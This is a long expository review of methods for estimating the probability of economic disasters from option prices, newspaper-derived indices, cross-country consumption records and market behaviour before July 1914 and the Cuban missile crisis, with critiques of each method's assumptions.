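Backus and colleagues tried to separate the probability of a crash from what investors pay for protection against it. They modelled share returns as ordinary fluctuations plus occasional jumps, and estimated the real-world jumps from past returns and the risk-neutral jumps from S&P 500 option prices between 1987 and 2003. The real-world jumps were frequent and small, occurring about 1.5 times a year and averaging −2.6%. The risk-neutral jumps averaged −4.8%, and their size varied about four times as much.

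In later slides with the same title, Backus, Chernov and Martin (2011) translated these results into consumption growth and compared them with a model based on historical disasters. The sizes of the falls in the last two rows follow from their targets of 2% average growth and a 3.5% standard deviation.

| | Based on historical disasters | Based on option prices |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps per year | 0.01 | 1.39 |
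| Average effect on consumption | −26% | −0.6% |
| Yearly chance of a fall of 8% or more | 0.90% | 0.86% |
| Yearly chance of a fall of 14% or more | 0.79% | 0.02% |

The two agree on moderate falls but differ by a factor of 40 on severe ones. Pindyck and Wang's estimate also matched the historical record for moderate losses but was far below it for larger ones, perhaps for a similar reason. In both cases, the real-world size of a jump is estimated from US share returns in a period without an economic disaster.

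Seo and Wachter (2016), in *Option prices in a model with stochastic disaster risk*, attribute the mismatch between rare-disaster models and option prices to the assumption that the probability of disaster never changes. An option's implied volatility is the amount of ordinary fluctuation that would justify its price if crashes did not exist, so a higher price means a higher implied volatility. For three-month puts on the S&P 500 from 1996 to 2012, implied volatility averaged 21% at a strike equal to the current index and 24% at a strike 6% lower. A model with a constant probability of rare disasters gives 11% and 20%. Backus and colleagues had also found that implied volatility in such a model rises much too steeply as the strike falls.

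As in Barro's model, share prices are too steady in normal times, with a volatility of about 5% a year against an actual 16%, so puts with strikes near the current price are far too cheap. Raising γ from 3 to 4 increases the two implied volatilities to 17% and 27%, which brings the first closer to the data but makes the second too high. If the probability of disaster varies as in Wachter's model, share prices also fluctuate in years without a disaster, and the implied volatility at the current price rises to 20%. Seo and Wachter kept the parameters Wachter had already used for shares, including the sizes of historical disasters, rather than adjusting them to fit option prices.

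This removes the contradiction between options and the historical record, but it does not show that investors expected disasters of historical size. The lowest strike in the comparison is only 6% below the index. When Seo and Wachter replaced their distribution of disaster sizes with one that has far fewer extreme losses, option prices hardly changed. Puts with strikes this close to the current price contain little information about whether investors expected a 30% disaster or a 60% one. Seo and Wachter have to use the consumption data to argue against frequent small disasters.

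### Using many firms instead of one index

In 2014 Bryan Kelly and Hao Jiang measured the risk of extreme losses from share returns, without using options. They fit a power law to the worst 5% of returns on individual shares and let its exponent change over time. Suppose that the cut-off in some month is a loss of 10%. If 18% of the returns beyond it are losses of 20% or more, the exponent is about 2.5. If 25% are, the exponent is 2 and extreme losses have become more common. An index gives only one set of option prices per month, but thousands of firms have shares, so the method has enough bad returns to track this risk from month to month, even when the market as a whole is calm.

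Emil Siriwardane's 2015 study uses the prices of short-term options on a broad range of American firms to construct a common factor for the risk of sudden jumps. He argues that this factor follows changes in the risk-neutral probability of an economic disaster. Barro and Liao find that their US series moves similarly to his probabilities.

Most crashes in single shares result from events at one company, such as a failed drug trial or the discovery of fraud, rather than from a national disaster. Both methods therefore assume that the risk of such crashes rises and falls with the risk to the whole economy. Even if it does, Kelly and Jiang measure the shape of losses, not the chance of a disaster, and Siriwardane's factor still includes the weight investors put on bad outcomes.

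### Short maturities, thin trading and sellers who may not pay

A six-month put pays only for what happens within six months. If investors became convinced that a disaster was likely in five years but impossible before then, the put's price would respond only to the chance that share prices fall before it expires. Dealers quote puts with maturities of two years and more, but Barro and Liao's formula is less accurate at those maturities because it leaves out interest, growth and repeated disasters.

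Puts with the lowest strikes contain the most information about severe disasters, but they seldom trade. The dealer whose data Barro and Liao use fills these gaps by interpolation. Barro and Liao argue that the dealer has good reason to be accurate, because competitors would exploit its mistakes. They also get similar results from exchange data, which has about a third fewer observations. This is only a partial check, because the dealer takes account of the same market prices.

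Extreme puts also have little influence on the result. With the parameters used above, a 30-day put with a strike of 50 costs about 1.4 cents on an index of 100, while a 180-day put with a strike of 90 costs about $2.40. Barro and Liao's regression minimises errors in cents rather than percentages, so the expensive puts count for much more. The estimated "disaster probability" therefore depends mainly on the price of protection against falls of 10–20%, from which the assumed power law is used to extrapolate to larger falls. This helps to explain why the series has a correlation of 0.96 with the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility.

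The buyer of a put also has to trust the seller to pay. Barro and Liao note that sellers of extreme puts earn a comfortable income almost all the time but suffer heavy losses in the largest disasters, when they owe the most. Clearing houses guarantee exchange-traded options, but a severe enough crash could bankrupt the clearing houses' members too. If buyers expect to receive payment in only half of all disasters, they will pay half as much for the put, and the formula will give half the probability they believe in. The error is likely to be largest for the most severe disasters.

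## Disaster probabilities from newspaper text

Option prices cover too short a period to show whether fear rises before disasters. The VIX starts in 1990 and its older version, the VXO, in 1986, and the United States has had no economic disaster on Barro's scale since then. Newspapers go back much further. If the frequency of certain front-page words rises and falls with the VIX in the years when both exist, those words can be used to estimate what the VIX would have been in 1917 or 1929.

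In *News implied volatility and disaster concerns*, Manela and Moreira (2017) use the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* to extend the VIX back to 1890. They call the result news implied volatility, or NVIX.

### From front pages to a volatility index

Their data are the titles and abstracts of front-page articles from July 1889 to December 2009. A program splits the text into single words and two-word phrases, and Manela and Moreira drop those that appear fewer than three times, which leaves 468,091 terms. For each month they calculate the share x of the text that each term makes up. They then look for weights w that turn these shares into the VIX:

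NVIX = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Manela and Moreira estimate the weights from the 168 months between 1996 and 2009. There are far more weights than months, so an ordinary regression could match the VIX exactly in countless ways, nearly all of them useless in any other period. They therefore use support vector regression, which ignores errors smaller than about 3.5 points and penalises large weights. The resulting weights are always a combination of the 168 months' word shares, so the computer has to find 168 numbers instead of 468,091. But the method cannot separate words that appear in the same months. If "peace" appears mostly in calm months and "Tolstoy" happens to appear in the same ones, they get similar weights.

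Manela and Moreira tested NVIX on the years 1986 to 1995, which they kept out of the training data. NVIX explains 91% of the variation in the VIX in the training months but only 19% in the test months. Its typical error in the test months is 7.5 points, which is large for an index that averages about 21. NVIX is therefore a noisy estimate of the VIX even in the decade just before its training data, and most of the series covers much earlier years.

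It peaks at sensible times, such as October 1929, October 1987 and August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. But it rises only from about 25 to 30 during the Great Depression, apart from a peak of 40 in the month of the crash, and it does not peak in March 2000, when the technology bubble burst.

### High readings and later returns

Investors who fear a disaster demand a higher return on shares, and they should receive it as long as no disaster occurs. Between 1945 and 2009, when the square of NVIX was one standard deviation higher, shares returned 3.3 percentage points more over the next year, relative to safe debt. The result hardly changes when Manela and Moreira control for the market's current or expected volatility. However, NVIX explains only about 3% of the variation in annual returns, and it does not reliably predict returns over one or three months.

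From 1896 to 2009 the relation is weaker, because the disasters investors feared sometimes happened. After removing the 46 of 1,367 months that fell in the year before a disaster began, Manela and Moreira find an extra return of 2.9 points.

To find out which fears matter, they sort the terms into five categories with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Only about 350 terms fit a category. The table compares how much each category moves NVIX with how much it contributes to the returns NVIX predicts one year ahead.

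| Category | Share of NVIX's movement before 1986 | Share of predicted returns, 1945–2009 | Share of predicted returns, 1896–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock markets | 52% | 0.3% | 8% |
| War | 6% | 17% | 53% |
| Banks and credit | 4% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Government | 3% | 57% | 27% |
| Natural disasters | 0.01% | 5% | 2% |
| Everything else | 36% | 20% | 8% |

About half of the variation in NVIX comes from newspaper coverage of the stock market, and since 1945 this half has been almost unrelated to later returns. The information that helps predict returns comes mainly from a few words about war and government. The government words follow changes in the tax on dividends, so Manela and Moreira interpret them as a fear of expropriation. A steep tax rise may be a disaster for shareholders, but it transfers wealth and does not necessarily reduce a country's consumption. More than half of what NVIX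 has detected since 1945 may therefore be a different risk from the one in Barro's model.

### High readings and later disasters

High returns after high readings could reflect a greater fear of disaster or, as with option prices, a rise in risk aversion. Manela and Moreira (2013), in an early draft of the paper titled *News Implied Volatility and Disaster Concerns*, point out that the timing of disasters can distinguish these explanations. If only risk aversion changes, disasters should not follow high readings more often than low ones.

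This test needs dates for the disasters. American consumption grew by 3% in 1929 and fell by 6.4% in 1930, so annual figures cannot show when the Depression began. In the published paper, a statistical model combines consumption with share prices to estimate, for each month, the probability that the economy has just entered a disaster. A crash counts as the start of a disaster only if consumption then stays weak. The model identifies three disasters: 1917 to 1921, October 1929 to January 1933, and June 1937 to 1939. It also assigns some probability to near misses such as 2008. Manela and Moreira keep NVIX out of the model because including it would tend to make the model find disasters wherever NVIX was high.

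The average chance of entering a disaster within a year is 3.8%. When NVIX squared is one standard deviation above its mean, the chance is 2.5 percentage points higher, or about 6.3%. The estimated increase is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 5.3 points. Adding credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier companies pay) to the controls makes the estimate insignificant, although its size hardly changes.

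The result is imprecise because it rests on only three clear disasters, and not all of them are clean cases of foresight. When the first began in 1917, Europe had been at war for almost three years, so the front page was full of news about a catastrophe that was already happening.

### From volatility to a probability

In their draft, Manela and Moreira derive a formula that links the VIX to the probability p of a disaster in the next 30 days, the period the VIX covers:

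p = (VIX² − N²) / (D² − N²)

N is the level the VIX would have if a disaster were impossible, and D is its level if one were certain. If N is 15 and D is 100, a VIX of 20 implies a disaster probability of 1.8%, and a VIX of 30 implies 6.9%. If D is 150 instead, the same readings imply 0.8% and 3.0%. Nobody has observed D, which depends on the size of the disaster and on risk aversion. Like Barro and Liao's method, this one treats every change in the signal as a change in p.

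Manela and Moreira therefore use only the shape of the formula, in which the probability rises linearly with the square of the index. They take the slope from the disaster test. They estimate that a rise in NVIX from 25 to 30 adds nearly three percentage points to the chance of a disaster within a year. The implied probability is below 9.5% more than 95% of the time, close to what Wachter assumed. But the slope comes from the same three disasters as the test, so these probabilities are no more certain than the test's result.

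The draft also estimates how quickly a rise in the hazard fades, by comparing forecasts over different periods. A rise that fades by 10% a month adds 2.6 times as much risk over a year as over three months, compared with 1.9 times if it fades by 20% a month. In the published paper, 80% of a rise in the probability remains after one month, which gives a half-life of about three months. Wachter assumed that 99.3% remains, which gives a half-life of nearly nine years. If the published figure is right, disaster fears cannot explain why share prices stay high or low relative to earnings for a decade at a time. The short half-life could also mean that newspaper coverage fades faster than the danger.

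### What changed before publication

The draft and the published paper report almost the same result for the return test but different results for the disaster test. The table gives effects for a one-standard-deviation rise in NVIX squared, and the returns are for disaster-free periods since 1896.

| | 2013 draft | 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the VIX explained, 1986–1995 | 34% | 19% |
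| Extra return over the next year | 2.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Number of disasters | 13 | 3 |
| Extra chance of disaster within three months | 4 points | 0.6 points |
| Extra chance of disaster within a year | 6 points | 2.5 points |
| Time for half of a rise in the hazard to fade | 4–8 months | about 3 months |

The draft defined disasters more simply. It multiplied each month's fall in share prices by the fall in economic activity over six months and selected the worst months, several of which belong to the same depression. High readings in the middle of a slump could therefore count as predicting the next bad month of the same slump. The published test counts only the start of a disaster and controls for whether one is already under way, which probably explains much of the fall from 4 points to 0.6.

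The draft also reports the test for 1938 to 2009 alone, a period with two disasters, and finds no significant effect. It notes that the VIX was unusually low shortly before the crash of 2008. A newspaper index trained to imitate the VIX is likely to be low too before disasters that option traders don't anticipate.

In slides with the same title, Manela and Moreira (2015) still report the 34% fit, and they attribute 47% of the variation in the risk premium to war and 23% to government. The published abstract names the same two categories, but the paper's introduction gives 53% and 27%, so the finding that war and government are important is more reliable than the exact percentages.

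### Counting articles and counting crises

A simpler method, which needs no option prices, is to choose words connected with a danger and count the newspaper articles that contain them. Caldara and Iacoviello (2022), in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, do this for wars, terrorism and international tensions. Their main index covers ten newspapers since 1985, and a historical version covers three since 1900. The index spikes around both world wars, at the start of the Korean War, during the Cuban missile crisis and after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

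The index measures the share of newspaper articles that match its search terms, so a doubling does not mean that war is twice as likely. Caldara and Iacoviello find that investment and employment tend to fall after high readings, and that economic disasters are more probable when the index is high. This is some evidence that the index measures more than media attention. But the world wars produced both the largest spikes and many of the disasters in the historical data, so the link with disasters probably depends heavily on those two events.

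Their method can count threats separately from acts that have already happened. A 2026 conference paper, *The Pricing of Geopolitical Tensions over a Century*, finds that threats affect the risk premium even after controlling for NVIX and several other news indices, while the link between acts and the premium is weaker and less stable. This makes sense if investors care about what may happen next. An index that separates threats from acts is therefore better for estimating a hazard than one that mixes them.

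The choice of words matters too. Manela and Moreira tested a well-known index that counts articles about uncertain economic policy, and found that it did not predict share returns even as the only predictor.

In a 2011 study, Henk Berkman, Ben Jacobsen and John Lee built a monthly crisis index from a database of international crises instead of newspaper text. Political scientists compile the database, recording confrontations in which a government saw a serious threat, a limited time to respond and a raised chance of war. When the index rises, share prices around the world tend to fall and become more volatile. Most crises end without a disaster, so the index draws on far more events than a list of disasters would. But Berkman, Jacobsen and Lee test it mainly against share returns, which shows that investors respond to crises but doesn't show that economic disasters follow them.

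The database includes crises even if newspapers wrote little about them, which is an advantage over counting articles. But the researchers who record crises know how they ended, and a plain count gives the Cuban missile crisis the same weight as a border clash. The count also misses financial panics, pandemics and accidents with new technology, unless they lead to a confrontation between states.

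### Attention and hazard

BBVA Research's *Geopolitical risk and economic policy uncertainty* (2025) states the assumption behind news indices, which is that more coverage of an issue means more uncertainty and less coverage means less concern. This assumption can fail in several ways.

News coverage often follows events. The war component of NVIX jumped from 0.75 in November 1941 to 2.47 in December, but Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, so most of that month's front pages came after the attack. The component reached its highest value, 3.83, in June 1944, when the Allies landed in Normandy, although the danger to the American economy was probably falling by then. The *Journal* called the landing the beginning of the end of the wartime economy.

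Editors also have limited space, and NVIX uses shares of the text, so extra coverage of one subject reduces the share left for others. Two hazards that rise together therefore compete for space on the same front page. Manela and Moreira note in their draft that coverage of the Second World War displaced the growing coverage of government, which returned when the war ended.

Words change their meaning and importance over a century. Manela and Moreira mention "Japanese navy", which suggested something very different in the 1940s than it does now. As a check, they trained the same method on the actual volatility of share prices, which is known for the whole period. The typical error was 10.7 points before 1986, only slightly higher than the 9.6 points in 1986–1995. This is reassuring for volatility, but those estimates depend heavily on "stock" and "market", whose meanings have hardly changed.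 The check is much weaker evidence about words for rare dangers. In NVIX, for example, "oil" and "gold" have negative weights, so headlines about the oil embargo of 1973 or the end of the gold standard would have lowered the index.

Word counts also fail to separate current news from articles about past events. The draft lists the fiftieth anniversary of the 1929 crash among the reasons for NVIX's peak in October 1979. In *The AI-GPR Index*, Iacoviello and Tong (2026) make the same criticism of dictionary methods, which cannot easily distinguish reports of a current war from articles about the Second World War. Instead of a dictionary, they use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to score about five million articles from three American newspapers, published between 1960 and 2025, for the intensity of geopolitical risk. They say this reduces false positives.

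An intensity score is still not a probability, and it still depends on what editors chose to print. The language model also introduces hindsight, because its training data include accounts of how the Cold War ended. It may score an article from October 1962 differently than a reader would have at the time, before anyone knew the missile crisis would end peacefully. Manela and Moreira considered a similar objection to training on recent years and found it implausible for word counts, which contain very little hindsight. The objection is much harder to dismiss for a language model. A test of whether such scores predict disasters would need a model trained only on text from before each disaster, or at least articles with names and dates hidden.

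New dangers are the hardest to measure from newspaper text. The weights in NVIX are combinations of word shares from 1996 to 2009, so any term that never appeared on the front page in those years has a weight of zero. If headlines described an AI catastrophe only in new terms, the index would not respond until the coverage also used familiar words such as "stock", "banks" or "war". A language model can detect a danger described in unfamiliar words, but only if its instructions cover that kind of danger. Its scores also could not be calibrated against past AI catastrophes, because there would be none.

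## Estimates from the historical record of disasters

In Wachter's model, share prices that are low relative to company earnings mean that the hazard is high. She applied this to American shares since 1880 and found a peak of 14% a year in 1920. Suppose somebody now asks why shares were so cheap in 1920, and an economist answers that the hazard was 14%. The answer is true by construction, because the 14% came from the share prices. Almost any history of prices would have produced a matching history of the hazard. (The exceptions are a few dates when shares were so expensive that the formula gave a negative hazard, which Wachter set to zero.)

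Because of this circularity, the prices cannot also be evidence for the 14%, though the figure may still be right. Economists have called disaster risk "dark matter" because they infer it from its effect on prices and cannot observe it directly. *Measuring Macroeconomic Tail Risk* (Marfè and Pénasse, 2024) raises the same objection to option prices, since an estimate that assumes a disaster model cannot be used to show that the model is false. Avoiding the circularity requires estimating the probability without prices and then checking whether prices are consistent with it.

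### A probability from consumption alone

Huang and colleagues use 6,189 country-years of data on consumption per person, covering 42 economies from 1833 to 2014. They use output where early consumption data are missing. Their model has a hidden index for the world and another for each country, and the logistic function introduced earlier turns each into a probability. Apart from random steps and jumps, the world index moves 27% of the way back to its normal level each year, and a country's index moves 40% of the way.

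The world index jumps in the year after a world disaster and after unexpected events, which happen in 2.6% of years. A country's index can jump because of an unexpected event in that country. It also jumps in 95% of cases when the world is in a disaster, and in 46% of cases when the country was in a disaster the year before.

The table follows one country through a disaster, using the average jump of 1.92 and leaving out the random steps.

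| Year | What happens | Index | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unusual | −3.98 | 1.8% |
| 1 | A world disaster begins, and the country falls into it | −2.06 | 11% |
| 2 | The world disaster continues, and the country's own disaster adds a second jump | 1.01 | 73% |
| 3 | No jump | −1.00 | 27% |
| 4 | No jump | −2.20 | 10% |
| 5 | No jump | −2.92 | 5% |

In year 2, 60% of the first jump remains and two more occur, so the index is −3.98 + 0.597 × 1.92 + 2 × 1.92 = 1.01. Equal jumps change the probability by different amounts because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle. The jump in year 1 adds 9 percentage points, while the second jump in year 2 adds about 45.

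Nobody observes the index or which years count as disasters, so Huang and colleagues estimate everything together by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a form of Bayesian simulation. The computer starts from deliberately vague assumptions and tries out complete histories, each with its own index path, disaster years and damage. The better a history fits the consumption data, the more often the computer visits it. Four runs of a million steps each, started far apart, converged on similar results. The estimate for 1931 is the average probability for that year across the histories in the second half of the runs.

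The world probability is above 50% in 1914–1916, 1931 and 1940–1944, and above 25% in 22 of the 182 years. At the country level, the method also detects the Chilean coup of 1973 and the Greek debt crisis of 2010–2012. Some results are odd. Switzerland has a probability of at least 20% in 33 of the 38 years from 1853 to 1890, which probably reflects poor early data. China's probability reaches only 20–25% during the famine of 1959–1961, one of the deadliest in history, which shows that consumption per person is a poor measure of deaths.

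These figures give the chance of being in a disaster in a given year. In a quiet year, this is nearly the same as the hazard rate, the chance that a new disaster starts. During a disaster, it is mostly the chance that the disaster continues. In simulations, a country spends 12% of its years in disasters, which last about two years each. This implies that a country not in a disaster has, on average, a roughly 7% chance of entering one each year. Many of these disasters are mild. The average fall is 12%, or 22% if only falls of 10% or more are counted.

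The published path also reflects hindsight. The index moves gradually, so the outbreak of war in 1914 raises the estimated index for 1913. The world probability is above 25% in 1913 and above 10% in 1928 and 1936, but estimates made in those years, without later data, might have been lower.

A more basic limitation is that the index affects consumption only by making disasters more or less likely. If the danger rises for a few years and no disaster follows, consumption looks the same as if the danger had never risen. The world probability did not exceed 10% in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. *Learning with Rare Disasters* (Wachter and Zhu, 2024) studies investors with a similar problem, who revise their estimate of a hidden hazard when a disaster happens. They can rationally believe for years that the danger is high when it has already fallen, and they would presumably also be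 slow to notice a rise.

### Do share prices agree?

These probabilities were estimated without using prices, so share prices can be used to test them. The average equity premium cannot, because Huang and colleagues choose γ to match it. They need a γ of 5.2, compared with 5.9 and 6.4 in two earlier models that also allow for recoveries, one of them by Nakamura and colleagues. This result depends on a parameter for how willing people are to shift consumption between years, which they assume is 2. If it is 1, the same γ produces a premium of 3.9 percentage points instead of 7.15.

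Volatility is a better test of the model, which does only moderately well on it. The annual return on shares relative to bills has a standard deviation of 10.6% in the model and 24.5% in the data.

A high index should also predict high returns. Huang and colleagues tested this by re-estimating the index for every year from 1920, using only data up to that year. A rise of one unit, or about 5.5 percentage points of disaster probability, predicts an extra return of 3.1 points a year over the next three years. For one year ahead, their table gives 1.9 points but their text gives 0.91. The relation is statistically significant but weak. The index explains 3.3% of the variation in returns over ten years and 0.2% over one year, compared with 7.5% over one year in the model's simulations.

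The predictions they call out-of-sample are only partly so. The index for 1930 uses no later data, but the regression that links the index to returns covers the whole period, so an investor in 1930 could not have known the size of the effect. The index also predicts large falls in consumption, and does so best one year ahead. Part of this success must come from disasters that were already under way.

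### Three histories of American risk

Wachter estimates the American disaster probability from share prices, Barro and Liao from put options, and Huang and colleagues from consumption.

| | From share prices | From option prices | From consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 14% | – | over 60% |
| 1932 | 12.5% | – | over 60% |
| 1982 | 10.8% | – | 2% |
| Peak in 2008–2009 | 5% | 42% | 4% |

The gap in 1920 and 1932 is less dramatic than it looks because those were disaster years. The consumption-based figures include the chance that an existing disaster continues, while Wachter estimates only the hazard of a new one.

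The estimates for 1982 do disagree. Huang and colleagues consider theirs more accurate because they find no event in the early 1980s that might have cut American consumption much. But even if the hazard really was 10.8%, there was still about a 90% chance of getting through the year without a disaster. Wachter associates the high readings of the 1980s with fear of a third world war, and consumption data don't measure how close that war came.

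The 42% is the highest monthly estimate in Barro and Liao's series, and monthly estimates spike more sharply than yearly ones, as Marfè and Pénasse point out. But even the series' average from 1994 to 2018, 6.2% a year, is above the 4% estimated from consumption for the worst of the crisis. Different assumptions about risk aversion explain some of the gap. Raising γ from 3 to 5.2, and adjusting the power law so that the formula still fits prices across strikes, lowers the 42% to about 26%. Huang and colleagues suspect that option prices also reflect financial risks that have little to do with consumption. This is plausible, but their 4% estimate also relies on data up to 2014, which show that no American collapse followed the crisis.

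### Forecasting the worst outcomes

Marfè and Pénasse look for conditions that tend to come before large falls in consumption. For 42 countries since 1900, they collect 18 predictors, including recessions, wars, coups, famines, banking crises, credit growth, stock market volatility and the ratio of dividends to share prices. They define a crisis as three-year consumption growth at least two standard deviations below the country's norm. By this definition, 4.1% of country-years are crises. In a stable economy the fall can be well under 10%, so these crises include milder events than Barro's disasters, such as the American slump that began in 2007.

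An ordinary regression predicts average growth. Marfè and Pénasse use quantile regressions, which can predict the level that growth has a 5% chance of falling below. They estimate twelve such levels, from the worst 1% of outcomes to the median, and fit a curve through them. Suppose there is a 2% chance of growth more than 2.3 standard deviations below normal, and a 5% chance of growth more than 1.8 below. The threshold for a crisis lies between those two levels, so the chance of a crisis is about 3.5%. The method uses data from ordinary recessions as well as crises, which helps because crises are rare.

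The estimated probability of a crisis in the United States is mostly between 1% and 5%. Considered separately, being in a recession adds 3.1 percentage points to the chance of a crisis, and being at war adds 6.8.

If we pick one crisis and one non-crisis at random, the crisis has the higher estimated probability 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure is 68% when Marfè and Pénasse forecast each year using only earlier data. This is a real but modest ability to forecast. The figure is still 67% when they remove all asset prices from the predictors.

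These results also allow a test that avoids the circularity. If a rare-disaster model with a single hidden hazard were strictly true, no other variable could improve on option prices in forecasting disasters. Options have too short a history to check this, so Marfè and Pénasse substitute stock market volatility, which has a correlation of 0.92 with option-implied disaster probabilities. Volatility alone scores only 55%, as does Manela and Moreira's newspaper index, so the strict version of the model fails. The evidence fits a looser version better, because the American crisis probability estimated without asset prices has a correlation of 0.45 with the dividend-price ratio, which means that shares tend to be cheap relative to dividends when the estimated danger is high.

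### Many countries and a new threat

No single country has had enough disasters for this kind of estimation, so both studies pool data across countries. Marfè and Pénasse require each predictor to have the same effect in every country. This can't be exactly right, but it reduces noise. When they estimate the effects using 21 randomly chosen countries and forecast crises in the other 21, the accuracy is similar. The forecasts get much worse when they allow the effects of global variables to differ between countries. Huang and colleagues find similar parameters for rich and poorer countries, and for data that end in 1920, 1950 or 1980.

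However, the histories of the 42 countries are not independent. About 65% of the variation in Marfè and Pénasse's crisis probabilities is common to all countries. The world index of Huang and colleagues relies mainly on four periods of disaster, so its normal level is uncertain. Two standard deviations either way give a world probability between 0.9% and 3.8% a year.

Pooling countries' records helps least with a threat that would strike everywhere at once. Suppose ten years pass without an AI catastrophe in any of the 42 countries. If each country faced a separate risk, there would be 420 years of observation, and the rule of three would exclude a hazard above 0.7% a year. But if one catastrophe would hit all of them together, there are only ten years of observation, which exclude only a hazard above 26% a year.

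We also cannot estimate the importance of a warning sign that has never preceded a disaster. The computing power used to train AI systems, for example, was close to zero for most of the period and then rose steeply. If we added it to the list of predictors, it would probably look like a sign of safety, or else like a cause of the damage from Covid-19, because the pandemic came in the same years. Even for familiar signs, estimates differ between datasets. Fast credit growth comes before worse economic outcomes in most studies of the period since 1945, but in the longer data of Marfè and Pénasse it is associated with a lower risk of crisis.

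Covid-19 is the closest example of a new threat in these data. The predictors end in 2017, so forecasts for the years up to 2020 used information about recessions, wars and debts from before the virus appeared. Even the natural-disaster indicators, which include the 1918 influenza pandemic, contribute little to the estimated probabilities.

The unexpected jumps in the model of Huang and colleagues may be a better starting point for estimating the risk from new threats. They affect the world index about once every 38 years, and an average jump raises the world disaster probability from 1.8% to 5.7%. If new technologies cause such jumps about as often as surprises of all kinds have since 1833, these figures are a reasonable first guess for disasters that people survive. Estimating AI's share of that risk would require a separate argument, and consumption data can't be used to estimate the risk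 of extinction.

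## How market signals behaved before past catastrophes and near-catastrophes

Consumption data show almost nothing unusual in 1962, because they don't record dangers that pass without a disaster. Market prices might, because investors had to value shares on 23 October 1962 without knowing how the Cuban missile crisis would end. We now know how that crisis ended, and what followed July 1914 and February 2020, so we can check whether prices moved in time and by how much.

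### July 1914

A Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria-Hungary on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were fighting too. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008) gives weekly yields on the great powers' government bonds. A bond's yield rises when investors sell the bond and its price falls.

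| 1914 | Britain | France | Germany | Russia | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 3.33% | 3.59% | 3.90% | 4.13% | 4.71% |
| 10 July | 3.30% | 3.62% | 3.92% | 4.13% | 4.65% |
| 17 July | 3.29% | 3.62% | 3.92% | 4.13% | 4.94% |
| 24 July | 3.33% | 3.69% | 3.95% | 4.13% | 5.00% |
| 31 July | 3.55% | 3.64% | 4.11% | 4.24% | 5.13% |

On 24 July 1914, the yield on consols, British bonds with no repayment date, was the same as it had been two days before the assassination. Only Austrian bond yields rose early, by 0.29 percentage points in the week to 17 July, several days before Austria sent Serbia its ultimatum. A careful reader could have learned from these prices that Austria was heading for trouble, but not that Britain was. The earliest English-language report Ferguson can find that the crisis might hurt markets appeared on page 19 of the London *Times* on 22 July.

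The signal then disappeared as the stock exchanges closed, Vienna on 27 July and London and New York on the 31st. London did not reopen until January. Ferguson calculates from scattered trades, some of them made in the street, that consols had lost 9% and Austrian bonds 23% by the end of 1914. By 1920, holders of British government bonds had lost 46% after inflation.

Prices may have stayed flat in early July because investors thought a great war unlikely, or because they expected a short and cheap one. If they expected war to cut consol prices by 9%, a rise of ten percentage points in its probability would have lifted the yield only from 3.33% to 3.36%. The yield had moved more than that in the week to 19 June, when it fell from 3.39% to 3.34% for no obvious reason. If they expected a 46% loss, the same rise in probability would have lifted the yield to about 3.49%, which would have been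 easy to see. So investors did not see a much higher chance of the war that actually came, but we can't tell from prices whether they misjudged its probability or its severity.

Ferguson thinks the First World War was uncertain rather than probable, meaning that nobody could have calculated its odds. He argues that London's well-informed bankers would have seen the war coming if it had been highly probable, so the historians who describe a long slide into war must be wrong. This argument assumes that the bankers judged well, which is what the case is supposed to test. Political events also seemed to affect London bonds much less between 1881 and 1914 than in the previous four decades, and Ferguson (2006) asks why in *Political risk and the international bond market*.

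Investors reacted sooner before the Second World War than before the First. German bonds fell in London almost from the day Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds started to slide in 1935, before German troops entered the Rhineland. Ferguson believes that investors had learned from 1914. But many governments were defaulting in the depression for reasons unrelated to war, so only part of these falls reflects fear of war. Investors also seem to have underestimated the worst outcome. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) cites research by Jedrzej Bialkowski and Ehud Ronn which found that the main French and Polish share indices fell by less than 25% from their earlier peaks, although both countries faced the loss of their sovereignty.

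### October 1962

President Kennedy told Americans about the Soviet missiles in Cuba on television on the evening of 22 October 1962. The next day, American shares fell by 2.63% and yields on US Treasury bonds barely moved, according to *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?* (Finer, 2021). Time magazine reported the biggest drop in the Dow Jones index for four months, and a rush into gold and commodities. But shares had fallen by 6.95% on 28 May that year, for no clearly identified reason.

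Burdekin and Siklos estimate that returns were about 0.4 points lower than usual on each day between 16 and 28 October. That adds up to roughly 3.4% over nine trading days, five of which came before most investors knew about the missiles. They also report that the crisis made uncertainty more damaging on the worst days for shares. This result is hard to interpret because they measure uncertainty by the kurtosis of returns over three days. Under the usual formula, the kurtosis of any three different numbers is 1.5, so they must have calculated it differently.

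The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was roughly flat over the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis. Market Monetarist's *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014) suggests that the history books may therefore have exaggerated the danger, but prices can only reflect what somebody knows, so a calm market is weak evidence about a hazard that even the White House underestimated. American intelligence believed there were 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba when there were 43,000, and did not know that they had tactical nuclear weapons.

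If investors expected a nuclear war to halve both share prices and consumption, and had seen no danger before the speech, a fall of 2.63% implies a risk-neutral probability of war of about 5.3%. Using the conversion from the section on options, this means investors believed the probability was 1.4% if their risk aversion γ was 2, or 0.35% if γ was 4. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If investors had agreed with him, shares should have fallen by at least 17%, even before allowing for risk aversion.

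Finer makes a more careful comparison, using opinion polls and a list of past crises to estimate that people gave such a crisis a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war. His model also allows for tension that share prices already reflected before the speech, which the simple calculation ignores. Even so, he can match the small fall in prices only with a γ of about 2.0 if war would halve survivors' consumption, or 1.4 if it would destroy 90% of it, whereas Barro used 4. Finer suggests that investors may have underreacted, that they may have been less averse to risk than economists assume, or that the polls may be a poor guide to what investors thought.

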